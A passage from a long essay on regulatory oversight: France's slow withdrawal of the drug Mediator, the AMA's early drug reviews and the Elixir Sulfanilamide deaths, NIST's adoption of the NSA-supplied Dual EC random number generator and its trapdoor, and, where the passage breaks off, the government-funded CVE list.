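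Two reports in 1999 were harder to dismiss because neither patient was taking another drug that could have contributed to the illness. In February a doctor reported a damaged aortic valve to the Marseille centre, and in June a Paris centre reported a case of pulmonary hypertension. That month the agency's pharmacovigilance unit sent the head of drug evaluation a note that linked the two illnesses to the drug's chemistry and urged a faster review. The inspectors found no reply. In July the national commission discussed benfluorex under "any other business", with papers that left out the valve case. Bensadon and colleagues concluded that the agency should have withdrawn the drug that year.

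Italy's drug agency raised the toxicity of norfenfluramine with its European counterparts in 1998, but the discussion continued without a decision. In October 2003, Spain's agency told the European Medicines Agency about a patient with a damaged heart valve. Servier then asked to withdraw the drug in Spain and Italy. The medical paper *Drug-Induced- or Rheumatic- Valvular Heart Disease in Patients Exposed to Benfluorex?* dates the Italian withdrawal to 2004 and the Spanish one to 2005. Because Servier withdrew the drug voluntarily, neither country had to rule that Mediator was dangerous, which probably made the withdrawals easier for France to ignore.

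In 2006 the Cour des comptes, France's state auditor, criticised the agency for saying nothing when a drug whose risks had long outweighed its benefits was withdrawn in Spain, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. The agency's director signed a reply that wrongly stated that Mediator was no longer on sale.

In March 2007 the national pharmacovigilance commission asked for a full reassessment. That July the agency ended the drug's approval for high blood fats but kept the one for diabetes, and it did not write to doctors about the change. The share of prescriptions outside the approved uses rose from about 20 percent to about 70 percent. Part of that rise must be due to the change itself, since prescriptions for high blood fats now counted as unapproved.

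### The studies that settled the question

Irène Frachon, a lung specialist at the university hospital in Brest, had seen pulmonary hypertension in patients taking Mediator, and severe valve disease in one. In *Benfluorex and Unexplained Valvular Heart Disease*, Frachon, Etienne and colleagues (2010) then searched their hospital's records from January 2003 to June 2009 for patients with a leaking mitral valve and found 682. Doctors had recorded a cause, such as infection or rheumatic fever, for 636 of them. Another 27 had no known cause, and the remaining 19 had too little information in their files to be classified.

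The cases were the 27 patients whose leak was unexplained. For each one, the team chose two controls of the same sex and similar age whose leak had a known cause. Nurses telephoned the patients or their families, and the patients' doctors, to ask which drugs the patients had taken. The nurses did not know which patients were cases and which were controls.

| | Took benfluorex | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
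| Unexplained leak (27 cases) | 19 | 8 |
| Explained leak (54 controls) | 3 | 51 |

The odds of having taken the drug were 19 to 8 among the cases and 3 to 51 among the controls. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 40.4. The sample was small, so the 95 percent confidence interval was wide, from 9.7 to 168.3.

The cases were also heavier than the controls and more often diabetic, which would have made their doctors more likely to prescribe Mediator. Adjusting for weight and diabetes lowered the ratio to 27.6. Adjusting for past use of dexfenfluramine as well lowered it to 17.1, with an interval from 3.5 to 83, and even 3.5 is a large effect. All three controls who had taken benfluorex started it after doctors had diagnosed their leak, so the drug could not have caused it. The study was limited because it covered one hospital, relied partly on memory and could not show whether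 larger doses did more damage.

A much larger study came from the national health insurer, a public body whose records cover most of the population. Catherine Hill, an epidemiologist, asked it to check Frachon's suspicion. The insurer's researchers compared how many people were hospitalized with valve disease among 43,044 diabetics who had taken benfluorex and 1,005,129 who had not. On 27 October 2009 the insurer sent the agency a preliminary report. According to Bensadon and colleagues, the covering letter described very high relative risks and a severe side effect that the drug probably caused.

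In *Letter to the Editor*, published in a medical journal, critics objected that this study's database did not record smoking or weight. They also argued that patients on benfluorex were taking at least one other diabetes drug, so they may have been sicker to begin with. The insurer's researchers had adjusted for age, sex and serious chronic illness, but this would not fully remove such differences.

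That is a fair criticism of any cohort study, but it does not apply to a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets which drug. Servier was running such a trial, REGULATE, to show that Mediator worked against diabetes. *Echocardiographic Evidence for Valvular Toxicity of Benfluorex* gives the results of the heart scans. New or worse valve leaks appeared in 82 patients on benfluorex and 33 on pioglitazone, another diabetes drug, for an odds ratio of 2.97 (interval 1.91 to 4.63). Most of the leaks were of the mildest grade and none caused symptoms, so the trial is little help in estimating how often the drug disabled or killed people. It is still the best evidence that benfluorex, rather than the patients' weight or diabetes, damaged the valves. Benfluorex also lowered blood sugar less than pioglitazone did.

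In July 2009 the national commission still preferred to wait for more studies, one of which would take at least another year. It judged the risk unacceptable on 29 September. The agency suspended Mediator from 30 November 2009 and withdrew it permanently in July 2010.

### How many people died

The inspectorate's second report, IGAS (2011), estimated 500 to 2,000 deaths. Medical Xpress' *French pharma firm ordered to pay millions over deadly diabetes drug* (2023) reported up to 1,800. Nobody could count the deaths directly, because a death certificate that records heart failure does not show whether a pill taken years earlier caused it.

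Researchers had to estimate the number from the insurer's data. According to a government reply to the Assemblée nationale, in summer 2010 the insurer looked at hospital stays, valve operations and deaths among people who had taken the drug in 2006. Estimating a total for 33 years of sales from those data requires assumptions about how many people took the drug in earlier decades, how long a damaged valve can still kill after a patient stops taking the drug, and whether people who took it to lose weight ran the same risk as diabetics. Different assumptions can easily produce a fourfold range.

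Compensation claims also indicate the extent of the harm, though they don't count deaths. By the company's own tally in Servier (2026), patients had filed 10,241 claims with the public compensation office by the end of July 2026. Another 1,183 had gone to the civil courts, where judges or court experts had examined 993 claims and attributed the illness to Mediator in 263. Many people who took Mediator and later had heart trouble would have had it anyway, which is also why individual doctors found the pattern so hard to see.

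### Why the agency did not act

The agency did not class Mediator as an appetite suppressant. In May 1995 the national commission decided to extend restrictions to "all" appetite suppressants, but the commission and the agency took this to mean only drugs approved for that use. Mediator was approved for blood fats and diabetes, so the restrictions did not cover it. Yet in the same year the health ministry banned pharmacists from using benfluorex in medicines they mixed themselves, because it was an appetite suppressant.

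This classification also distorted the evidence. When a patient taking both Mediator and dexfenfluramine developed pulmonary hypertension, specialists blamed dexfenfluramine, which they knew to be an appetite suppressant. Mediator's record therefore showed no such cases, so the specialists had no reason to question its classification.

The inspectors also found that the agency put the burden of proof on the wrong side, readily accepting weak evidence of a benefit but wanting near-certainty about a risk. It treated authorisation almost as a company's right, and saw withdrawal as going back on its word. In 1987 officials decided that the evidence did not support Mediator's use in diabetes. They confirmed this in 1995, and in April 1997 the agency removed the diabetes use from the authorisation. Two months later it sent Servier a letter restoring the diabetes use, a reversal that the inspectors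 called incomprehensible. The agency waited whenever Servier responded to its doubts by promising or delivering another study.

Yet a false alarm would have done patients little harm, because doctors had other treatments for diabetes and the agency itself thought that Mediator did little good. The agency should therefore have needed much less evidence of harm to act than it would for a drug that saves lives.

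Committees also judged the reports of harm one at a time. The pharmacovigilance unit downgraded the Marseille valve case to "doubtful" without consulting the technical committee or requesting the detailed file that the reporting doctor had sent. A sceptic can nearly always find another explanation for a single illness, but it is much harder to dismiss several similar cases in patients taking a drug that the body converts into a substance known to damage heart valves.

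Ties to the industry made all this worse. At least two of the agency's most senior officials formed financial ties with Servier after leaving. Outside experts did not always declare their interests, and a representative of the drug industry's trade association sat on the agency's commissions. Bensadon and colleagues concluded that the agency had a structural and cultural conflict of interest, because it was in effect producing expert opinions and decisions jointly with the industry. They did not blame the agency's funding, which resembled a tax on the industry. This case suggests that safety regulators can also be captured, through habit and shared work as much as through money. But the inspectors did not show that any particular payment or job changed a decision.

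### What the regulator could not know

The agency's best defence is that Servier deceived it. The Cour d'appel de Paris (2023), the appeal court that heard the criminal case, found that the company had knowingly hidden the drug's effect on appetite from the start. It also found that Servier had obscured how similarly the body breaks down benfluorex and fenfluramine.

According to extracts from the judgment translated by Prescrire, Servier left studies that mentioned appetite suppression out of its first application for authorisation, and removed the relevant passages from other results it included. A 1993 study showed that benfluorex and fenfluramine produced identical blood levels of norfenfluramine, but Servier did not volunteer it to the authorities when it applied to renew the authorisation in 1997. Such omissions weaken a regulator that depends on a company's own studies.

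Other facts count in the agency's favor. It made about 80,000 decisions a year, and the inspectors acknowledged that most of its staff worked hard. In 2000 it refused Servier's request to promote Mediator to a main treatment for diabetes. Two clear cases by 1999 were very few for a drug in such wide use, and the link looks more obvious now than it did then. Servier's representative at the trial, Emmanuel Canet, similarly said in the company's defense that there had been too few known cases, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. He conceded that Servier had not informed patients and doctors as fully as the risk required and had been wrong not to run a case-control study.

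The deception explains much of the delay before 1995, but much less of the delay afterwards. The drug's name was a clue, because the World Health Organization gives the ending "-orex" to appetite suppressants. Servier had tried to have the name changed and failed. The agency's own specialists began looking into the link in 1995 and put it in writing in 1999, but their warning did not reach the people who could act on it. The inspectors believed that none of the agency's successive directors had received a proper account of the drug's risks.

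### The verdicts

In March 2021 a Paris court convicted Servier of aggravated deception and involuntary manslaughter and injury. It also fined the agency €303,000 for having "seriously failed in its health policing mission", according to pharmaphorum's *Servier facing €431m penalties in new Mediator judgment*. The agency, by then renamed ANSM, did not appeal, according to its *Procès du Mediator* (2021).

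In December 2023, after 99 hearings, the appeal court upheld the earlier convictions and added two, for obtaining the drug's authorisation by fraud and for defrauding the health insurers that had paid for it. It fined six Servier companies a total of €9.2 million and ordered them to pay insurers €415.6 million for their losses. Jean-Philippe Seta, Servier's former second-in-command, received a four-year sentence, with one year to serve at home under electronic monitoring and the rest suspended. Prescrire's *Mediator° trial appeal* welcomed the judgment as a better reflection of the harm. The company and Seta appealed to France's highest court, and the case was still open when Prescrire published the extracts in December 2024.

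### Who got the drug withdrawn

The inspectors credited Prescrire, Frachon, Hill and Alain Weill, a doctor at the health insurer, with raising the alarm from outside the agency. Frachon made the suspicion impossible to ignore. The agency's specialists had suspected the drug for 14 years, but nobody there had run the fairly simple comparison that her team ran with one hospital's files.

Frachon's team and other outsiders needed the state's data to confirm the harm and its authority to end it. The team had only 27 cases from Brest, and only a body with the insurer's records could look up a million diabetics. The outsiders also had no power to take the drug off the market. Prescrire had followed Mediator for more than 20 years while doctors went on prescribing it.

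Frachon and Weill were outside the agency but still worked for public institutions, Frachon at a hospital and Weill at an insurer. Unlike the agency, they had not authorised Mediator and had no mistake to admit. The insurer was a second public body, of the kind Congress lost when it closed OTA, but it ran its study only after Hill asked for one. The inspectors warned against generalising from a single drug, although outside researchers also raised the alarm about rosiglitazone, another diabetes medicine.

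## The American Medical Association as the main reviewer of US drugs

In the early twentieth century, the main reviewer of drugs in the United States was the Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry, a committee that the American Medical Association (AMA) set up in 1905. Unlike the French drug agency, which had the power to stop sales of Mediator but was slow to use it, the Council could not stop a drug from being sold. A federal law of 1906 banned false labels on medicines, but until 1938 a company could sell a new drug without showing that it was safe.

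People outside government carried out nearly all drug oversight in these years, though government chemists took part. *Letter from Chicago* (Simmons, 1905), by the editor of the AMA's journal, lists 15 members of the new Council. Two of them worked for the government in Washington. Harvey Wiley headed the bureau that later became the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and L. F. Kebler ran its drug laboratory. The bureau had almost no law on medicines to enforce until 1906.

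### How the Council judged a drug

The Council began as a way to decide which advertisements the journal would print. Many medicines advertised to doctors had secret ingredients, and doctors prescribed them on the maker's word. Simmons wrote that the Council would judge products "whether offered for advertisement or not" and list the ones it approved in a book, *New and Nonofficial Remedies*.

A review usually began by checking what was in the product. For a June 1905 report, the Council's chemists bought sealed packages of headache remedies in several cities, and at least two chemists examined each one. Some makers had described their remedies as chemical compounds, but all were mixtures, and the main ingredient was acetanilid, a cheap painkiller that could poison the blood. One brand, Antikamnia, was 68 percent acetanilid. The AMA later set up its own laboratory for such work.

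The Council then checked the product against numbered rules. The maker had to disclose what the drug contained, make only claims that the evidence supported, and avoid names that hid the contents of a mixture. The Council also rejected mixtures it thought irrational. *New and Nonofficial Remedies*, a 1953 article by Stormont, the Council's secretary, gives the example of a pill that combined phenobarbital and atropine in fixed proportions. A doctor could not raise the dose of one without raising the other, so the patient was likely to get too much or too little of one of them.

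Sometimes the Council commissioned experiments. Several firms sold secretin, a hormone from the gut, as a remedy for poor digestion. The Council asked A. J. Carlson of the University of Chicago to test these products (Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry, 1922, *The Propaganda for Reform in Proprietary Medicines, Vol. 2 of 2*). Carlson's team found that the products contained no secretin. It also found that real secretin did nothing when given by mouth, or even in enormous doses straight into the intestine, so the remedies would have been useless even if they had contained it.

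The Council could also send its report to the maker for a reply. Naphey & Co., which sold "medicated uterine wafers", offered to remove the names of diseases from the package and to shorten the product's name. The Council still rejected the product, because the new name did not indicate the ingredients and the routine use of such a complex mixture made no medical sense. The Council listed accepted drugs in the book, and many rejections appeared in the journal with the reasons.

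### The sanction and its limits

The Council's only sanction was to keep a product out of the journal's advertising pages and the book. It could not fine a firm or stop a sale. Some state medical societies applied the same rule to their own journals and to the exhibits at their meetings. When the Council questioned one company's claims, the company replied that if the Council was not satisfied, it could only "delete it from your next issue".

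The sanction worked only if other journals joined in, and many did not. *The Abolition of Secret Remedies* (1905) said that few medical journals had mentioned the report on headache remedies more than three months after it came out. When the AMA asked the medical press to refuse advertisements for drugs that the Council had not approved, *Advertising Unofficial Preparations* (1908) called the request "gratuitous and unreasonable". *Inconsistency, Thou Art—A State Medical Journal* (1907) accused the Michigan society's journal of breaking its own rules on advertising. The last two papers were hostile to the Council, so their accusations should be treated with some caution, but the Council itself complained in 1922 that some large, old firms openly opposed it.

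The Council had a good explanation for why some drug makers supported it and others did not. A company that discovered a new chemical could patent it and sell it without competition for 17 years. A company that mixed well-known drugs could not get a patent, but it could invent a trade name and keep that for ever. The Council had "practically the undivided support" of companies that made new chemicals, since they had real discoveries to show. Makers of branded mixtures did not support it, because a review would tell doctors that they could prescribe the same ingredients themselves. The Council therefore got the least cooperation on the products that most needed checking. It thought these companies would cooperate only when doctors collectively stopped prescribing the products it had rejected.

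### Elixir Sulfanilamide

Sulfanilamide was one of the first drugs that worked against bacterial infections, and several US companies rushed to sell it in 1937. That June, a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers wanted it as a liquid, according to EBSCO's *Elixir sulfanilamide scandal*. The drug does not dissolve easily, but the company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that it would dissolve in diethylene glycol, an industrial chemical.

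The finished product was 72 percent diethylene glycol, 16 percent water and 10 percent sulfanilamide, with raspberry extract, saccharin and colouring, according to Global Health NOW's *Elixir Sulfanilamide*. Diethylene glycol is a deadly poison, and other laboratories had already published reports that it harmed animals, but Watkins did not know of them. The company did not test the mixture for toxicity, and no law required it to do so.

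According to the FDA's history of the episode, Massengill sent out the first shipments in early September. On 11 October, doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, told the AMA that an unfamiliar sulfanilamide product seemed to be killing patients. The AMA asked for samples and telegraphed the company to ask what the product contained. The AMA's laboratory isolated diethylene glycol as the poison, and the AMA warned the public through newspapers and radio. The FDA heard of the deaths only on 14 October, from a doctor in New York. An FDA inspector then confirmed that eight children and one adult had died.

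Later accounts disagree about who identified the solvent as the cause of the deaths. Akst, in *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, credits FDA investigators. The American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group, complains that the FDA has taken most of the credit for what the AMA did. The FDA's own history credits the AMA's laboratory, which is probably right, since an agency has little reason to give away credit.

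The poisoning put more than 300 people in hospital and killed 105, according to the American Institute of the History of Pharmacy's *Sulfanilamide and the Food Drug and Cosmetic Act*. Akst also reports 105 deaths, 71 of them adults. *Pharmacovigilance in High-Income Countries*, a review of drug-safety systems, reports 107 deaths.

Doctors noticed the harm within weeks because the deaths were sudden and close together, and they knew whom to tell. But the Council could not have kept the elixir off the market, since Massengill did not need its approval. The state did not prevent the deaths either. The FDA had surveyed sulfanilamide makers that summer, after medical journals warned about the drug, and had drafted a plan for regulating it, but the plan came too late.

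Once people were dying, only the government could seize the remaining bottles, and it needed a legal ground to do so. Selling a poisonous medicine was not in itself an offence, but the 1906 law did forbid misleading labels. Pharmacists understood an "elixir" to contain alcohol, and this one did not, so the FDA could seize it as mislabelled. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal ground to seize it.

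Congress was already considering a stronger drug law, and the deaths helped it pass in 1938. Companies now had to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. According to *An Appraisal of the New Drug and Cosmetic Legislation*, the government could also ask a court to order a firm to stop breaking the law, and it no longer had to prove intent to defraud when it challenged a false claim about what a drug could treat. The state took over the part of the Council's work that most needed legal force, but it did not yet require proof that a drug worked, which the Council had been asking about since 1905.

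### The registry of blood disorders

The 1938 law did little about harms too rare to show up before a drug went on sale. Parke-Davis launched the antibiotic chloramphenicol in 1949 as Chloromycetin, and within three years it was clear that the drug caused aplastic anaemia, in which the bone marrow stops making enough blood cells, in a small proportion of patients. Some 40 million Americans took it in the 1950s, according to Publishers Weekly's review of *Adverse Reactions*, Thomas Maeder's history of the drug.

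This harm was much harder to notice than the elixir's. *Potentially Hazardous Drugs in the Paediatric ICU*, a medical review, explains that chloramphenicol affects the marrow in two ways. One depends on the dose, and doctors can detect it with blood tests and reverse it by stopping the drug. The other, aplastic anaemia, used to kill about half of those who developed it. It does not depend on the dose and becomes irreversible weeks or months after treatment ends, so blood tests during treatment cannot prevent it. So long after treatment, the patient might have another doctor, and most doctors would never see a second case.

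In the 1950s the AMA therefore set up a national registry of blood disorders that patients had developed after taking a drug. Doctors sent in reports, and a panel of blood specialists tabulated them. The AMA later widened the registry to cover harmful drug reactions in general.

Pooling cases in this way could show that patients had often taken the same drug before developing the same illness, a pattern no single doctor could see. But like the French reports on Mediator, the cases could not show which drug had caused the illness when a patient had taken several, or how common the illness was. Suppose doctors had reported 400 cases among 40 million patients. The risk would appear to be one in 100,000, but if doctors had reported only a tenth of the cases they saw, the true risk would be one in 10,000. Publicity also distorts the count, because doctors who have read about chloramphenicol are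 more likely to ask whether an anaemic patient took it.

The AMA's original registry collected only reports of blood disorders, so it could not show whether these disorders made up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. A modern database can, because it also holds reports of rashes, fevers and everything else for comparison. Varkey and Kochuparambil (2026), in *Signal Detection of Antibiotic-Associated Hematologic Adverse Events*, used FDA reports from 2010 to 2023 to make this comparison with a reporting odds ratio. If 20 of 100 reports about one antibiotic mention aplastic anaemia, against 2 of 100 reports about other drugs, the odds are 20 to 80 and 2 to 98, a ratio of about 12. The actual ratio for chloramphenicol was 12.56, the highest of any antibiotic for this illness. The ratio does not measure a patient's risk of developing the illness.

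The registry was still issuing tabulations in 1967, but why it ended is less clear. The AMA dissolved the Council on Drugs, which ran the registry, in 1972, according to the National Library of Medicine's archive guide, *Joint meeting of the Council on Drugs and the National Research Council*. By then the state was also collecting reports. The FDA database that *Communicating dermatologic drug safety* searched for one drug has reports going back to 1969, and the British database goes back to 1964. Duplication would be a sensible reason to close a private registry, though the archive guide also mentions the AMA's internal politics.

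### Why the AMA dropped its seal

From 1930 companies could advertise the Council's approval with a Seal of Acceptance. In 1955 the AMA's board ended both the seal and the rule that a drug needed the Council's acceptance before its maker could advertise it in the journal. MPA Media's *Chainsaw vs. Sawbones*, an article in the chiropractic trade press, attributes the decision to the board's fears, apparently about legal liability. Chiropractors and the AMA were old enemies, but the motive the article reports is fairly innocent.

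The scheme also had practical problems. Stormont had admitted in 1953 that the book sometimes left out useful drugs, usually because the maker had not submitted them, and that parts of it were out of date as soon as it appeared. New drugs were arriving ever faster. The Council had at first judged whatever it chose, but by this time its coverage depended heavily on what companies sent in.

No public body was ready to take over the Council's control of advertising. Ruge explains in *Regulation of Prescription Drug Advertising* that before 1962 the FDA could regulate drug labels and the leaflets and letters sent to doctors, but not advertisements in medical journals. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices business practices, was responsible for those. But the law exempted advertisements meant only for doctors, as long as they listed the ingredients and contained no false statement of an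 important fact, because doctors were assumed to be able to judge for themselves.

| Period | Who required proof of safety before sale | Who checked drug advertisements in medical journals |
|---|---|---|
| 1905 to 1938 | nobody | the Council, where journals followed its rules |
| 1938 to 1955 | the FDA | the Council, where journals followed its rules |
| 1955 to 1962 | the FDA | the journals themselves, and the Federal Trade Commission with little power |
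| After 1962 | the FDA | the FDA |

For seven years there was no strong outside check on what companies told doctors in journal advertisements. The AMA was free to stop because its review had always been voluntary.

### Was it capture?

The AMA is suspected of giving up the seal to sell more advertising. In *The American Medical Association's Work for Consumer Protection*, written in the 1930s while he was editing the journal, Fishbein insisted that manufacturers paid nothing for reviews, unlike companies that pay their own auditors. But the AMA funded the Council's work from its publications, which sold advertising space to the companies under review, so it lost a possible advertiser with every refusal.

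Critics suspected favouritism as early as 1910, when *After All, What?!* suggested that manufacturers had learned to "stand in" with the AMA to protect their business. The Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Diabetic Bread, Goat Milk Formula, Soda, Sun Lamps, and Cigarettes* argues that the AMA in effect sold its endorsement, citing infant formula as an example. The AMA's Committee on Foods, which reviewed foods much as the Council reviewed drugs, required formula makers to advertise only to the medical profession, so formula was for many years one of the most advertised products in the AMA's journal. By the 1930s the journal also regularly ran cigarette advertisements. Fishbein boasted of an "absolutely consistent refusal" to advertise products that failed the councils' standards, but this policy did not keep out cigarettes, because they are not a medicine.

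The AMA earned a large income from advertising after 1955. Ruge reports that in 1963 it took in $10.1 million from advertising in its twelve scientific journals and a magazine for the public. That figure alone doesn't show how much the AMA gained by dropping the seal, because the market for new drugs was also growing quickly and companies would have bought more space anyway. Other medical publishers also came to depend on drug advertising. According to the Massachusetts Medical Society's *Swinging Copy and Sober Science*, the New England Journal of Medicine received about $2 million from drug advertising in 1968 and cost nearly $3 million to produce and distribute.

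In the AMA's defence, it gave up cigarette advertising shortly before it dropped the seal, at a cost of about $115,000 a year, as Time's *Out with the Weed* reported. This is a weak defence, since the sum was only about 1 percent of the AMA's advertising income in 1963, and the Council did not review tobacco companies. The blood registry is a stronger one, because it shows the AMA gathering evidence against one of the most profitable drugs on the market in the same decade as it dropped the seal.

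The AMA's change of position on trade names is harder to defend, and fear of lawsuits does not explain it. In 1922 the Council attacked trade names as a way to turn ordinary mixtures into permanent monopolies, and in 1953 Stormont was still encouraging firms to agree on common names that anyone could use. By the late 1960s, Ruge writes, the AMA generally sided with the industry against the FDA and urged doctors to prescribe by trade name.

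The risk of liability does not fully explain the 1955 decision. If the seal exposed the AMA to claims from injured patients, the board could have abolished the seal and still refused advertisements for drugs that the Council had found useless. Instead it also dropped the rule against those advertisements, which was the Council's only sanction. This does not prove that the board acted for money, but the AMA depended on the drug industry's advertising, and dropping the rule removed a reason to refuse it.

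## Dual EC and the CVE list: security work supplied by the US government

The French drug agency grew too close to a company it regulated, but in US encryption the pressure came from inside the government. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes encryption standards that federal agencies must follow and many companies adopt. The law requires it to consult the National Security Agency (NSA), which has deep expertise in codes. But NSA also intercepts and decodes communications, so it can benefit when a standard is weak. In 2006 NIST published a standard that included Dual EC, a random number generator that NSA had contributed and whose output it may have known how to predict.

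### Why encryption needs unpredictable numbers

Encryption scrambles a message with a key, which is a secret number. The method is usually public, so the message is only as safe as the key. A 128-bit key has more than 10^38 possible values, far too many for an eavesdropper to try. But an eavesdropper who can predict which keys a computer will choose needs to try only those.

Computers usually make keys with a pseudorandom generator, which expands a short random seed into a long stream of numbers that look random. At each step the generator uses a hidden number, called its state, to calculate some output and the next state. Anyone who learns the state can calculate the output that follows, including new keys. Programs often send some of the output unencrypted when they set up a secure connection, so a generator is safe only if nobody can work out its state from its output.

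### How Dual EC worked

Dual EC uses an elliptic curve, the set of points that satisfy an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, where all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a large prime. A rule for adding two points to get a third also lets a computer multiply a point by a whole number (3Q means Q + Q + Q). This is quick even when the multiplier has more than 70 digits, but no ordinary computer can then find the multiplier from the starting point and the result.

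The standard fixed two points on the curve, P and Q. If the current state is s, the next state is the x-coordinate of sP. The output is the x-coordinate of sQ with its first 16 bits removed.

Because of the way these curves are built, P is always some multiple of Q, so there is a number d for which P = dQ. An eavesdropper who knows d can find the state in four steps:

1. Take one block of output. On the 256-bit curve this is 30 bytes long and is missing only 16 bits of the x-coordinate of sQ.
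2. Try all 65,536 ways of filling in the missing bits. Only about half of them give a point that lies on the curve, which leaves about 32,768 candidates.
3. Multiply each candidate by d. One candidate is the true point sQ, and d times sQ is the same as s times dQ, which is sP. The x-coordinate of sP is the next state.
4. Run the generator forward from each possible state and discard those that do not match the next two bytes of output.

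In the third step, for example, if s is 5 and d is 3, the output comes from the point 5Q. The eavesdropper multiplies this by 3 to get 15Q. Since P is 3Q, 5P is also 15Q, so the eavesdropper has found 5P without knowing that s is 5.

Two Microsoft researchers, Shumow and Ferguson, tested the attack in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*. They did not know d for the official points, so they replaced Q with a point they had made themselves. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the state.

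Nobody can feasibly calculate the multiplier d from the points P and Q, but whoever chose the points could have picked d first and used it to compute one point from the other. The NSA supplied the points, and the standard did not explain where Q came from.

### The warnings NIST received

NSA had first offered Dual EC to X9, a private committee that writes standards for the financial industry. NIST took part in the committee and based its own standard on the draft. By 2005 people on the committee knew that Dual EC might contain a trapdoor, secret knowledge that lets its owner defeat a standard. Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, a set of web pages by cryptography researchers, traces the idea through patent filings by Certicom, an encryption company, which describe how to exploit the trapdoor and how to avoid it. According to Project Bullrun, the filings show that NSA had been told about the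 problem by 2005, and one application became public in July 2006, a month after NIST published the standard.

In early 2006, researchers found a second flaw, a slight bias in the output that let a program guess some bits a little better than chance. The archived timeline *Dual EC DRBG* credits Kristian Gjøsteen with the finding and puts the advantage at 0.0011. That is tiny, but a good generator should give no usable advantage. Removing more bits from each block would have fixed the bias and made the trapdoor impractical. Shumow and Ferguson later suggested removing half of each block, so that an attacker would have to guess 128 missing bits instead of 16. NSA told NIST that no such fix was needed, and NIST accepted this.

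NIST added a method for users to generate their own points, but a product had to include the original points to get NIST's certificate, and the standard gave no reason to use different ones. NIST revised the algorithm in March 2007. Project Bullrun explains that the trapdoor in the 2006 version was hard to exploit when a program mixed extra input into the generator, and that the revision removed this difficulty. It is unclear why NIST made the change.

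Shumow and Ferguson presented the attack at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They stated in their slides that they were not accusing NIST of deliberately putting in a trapdoor. That November, the security writer Bruce Schneier brought the problem to a wider audience in the Schneier on Security essay *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret numbers and had "no plans to withdraw the algorithm at this time". It kept endorsing Dual EC for almost six more years.

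How much harm this did is unclear. FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014) reported that Dual EC was not widely used, because experts had long suspected it. Yet more than 50 products or components with NIST certificates included it. Some versions of BSAFE, a software library that the security company RSA sold to other developers, used it by default, so a developer who built on BSAFE could have used Dual EC without choosing it.

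### The leak and the review

In September 2013 the New York Times, the Guardian and ProPublica published stories based on documents that the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden had leaked. One document described a programme to "[i]nsert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems" and to influence technical standards. A few days later NIST advised people to stop using Dual EC, and in April 2014 it withdrew its support for the algorithm.

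NIST also asked its advisory committee, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to review how the agency made encryption standards. The committee recruited seven outside experts, including the cryptographer Ron Rivest and the internet pioneer Vint Cerf. Each wrote a separate assessment, and the committee published all seven in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014). Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, put the main finding most bluntly, writing that NIST "failed to exercise independent judgment but instead deferred extensively to NSA".

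At the time, NIST had no specialist in elliptic curves. Its staff were short of time, so they concentrated on the generators they understood better and left Dual EC largely to NSA. They told the reviewers that they had kept the algorithm partly because the Defense Department was already using it. Steven Lipner of Microsoft, another reviewer, added that NSA wanted existing devices with Dual EC to qualify for NIST's certificate. When people asked about P and Q, NSA answered that it had generated them in a secure, classified way. Lipner thought this might be literally true, but no outsider could check it.

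NIST had some reason to trust NSA. In the 1970s NSA suggested changes to the Data Encryption Standard, an earlier NIST standard, without explaining them. Academic cryptographers later discovered that the changes protected it against a powerful attack they had not known about. But NSA also pushed for a shorter key, which weakened the standard. NIST therefore needed its own experts to judge whether NSA's advice would improve security or damage it.

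An agreement between the two agencies may have made it harder for NIST to refuse that advice. From 1989, a joint working group reviewed NIST's security techniques before the public saw them. If the agencies could not settle a dispute, either could take it to cabinet level or to the president, and NIST could not act on the matter until it was resolved. Felten thought NSA might have seen this as an effective veto, though he did not say NSA had used one over Dual EC. A new agreement in 2010 dropped the requirement to wait.

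The committee unanimously told NIST to hire more cryptographers and to make sure it could reject NSA's advice. It also recommended open competitions, in which researchers from anywhere propose algorithms and attack each other's. NIST had already chosen its main encryption standard, AES, this way.

### What the evidence shows about intent

Several facts are well documented. NSA contributed Dual EC, supplied the points and argued against fixing the bias. It also ran a programme to weaken commercial encryption. NSA knew about the possible trapdoor before NIST published the standard, and NIST knew about it too.

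Whether NSA had d can only be inferred, because nobody has published the number and the demonstration with substitute points proves only that a trapdoor was possible. Felten considered it "highly likely" that NSA had created one. Lipner saw "no clear signs of a deliberate attempt" by either agency to undermine the algorithm, though he said he was not writing as a cryptographer. An innocent wish to protect military devices that already used Dual EC could explain why NSA resisted changing the algorithm. Felten's reading fits the evidence better, because that wish doesn't explain why NSA kept the origin of the points secret when there were secure methods it could have made public.

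The reviewers might have settled more questions if they had seen all the records. NSA had to clear its correspondence with NIST before they could read it, and Felten wrote his assessment while some documents were still under legal review. Nobody from NSA attended their one full-day meeting. The Pentagon had similar control over the chapters it withheld from the Office of Technology Assessment's missile-defence report.

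NIST's motives are less in doubt. Felten found that its staff had believed in good faith that there was no trapdoor. One staff member told the reviewers that NIST had asked whether it thought there was a trapdoor, when it should have asked whether to standardise an algorithm that could have one. The second question was much easier to answer. The standard contained three other generators, so most users would have lost little if NIST had dropped Dual EC on suspicion alone.

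NIST knew of the danger, which researchers had discussed openly, and could have acted but decided not to. Outside researchers found the trapdoor without any special access because NIST publishes its algorithms. But they could not find out whether NSA had d, the secret number needed to use the trapdoor, and it took a leak from inside NSA to get the algorithm withdrawn.

### A list of software flaws with one payer

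The US government also pays for the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which much of the world uses to keep track of software flaws. The list gives each publicly reported flaw a number, whether the flaw is in a commercial product or in volunteer-run code. The researcher who reports a flaw, the software maker that fixes it and the hospital that checks whether its computers need the fix can use the number to be sure they are all dealing with the same problem.

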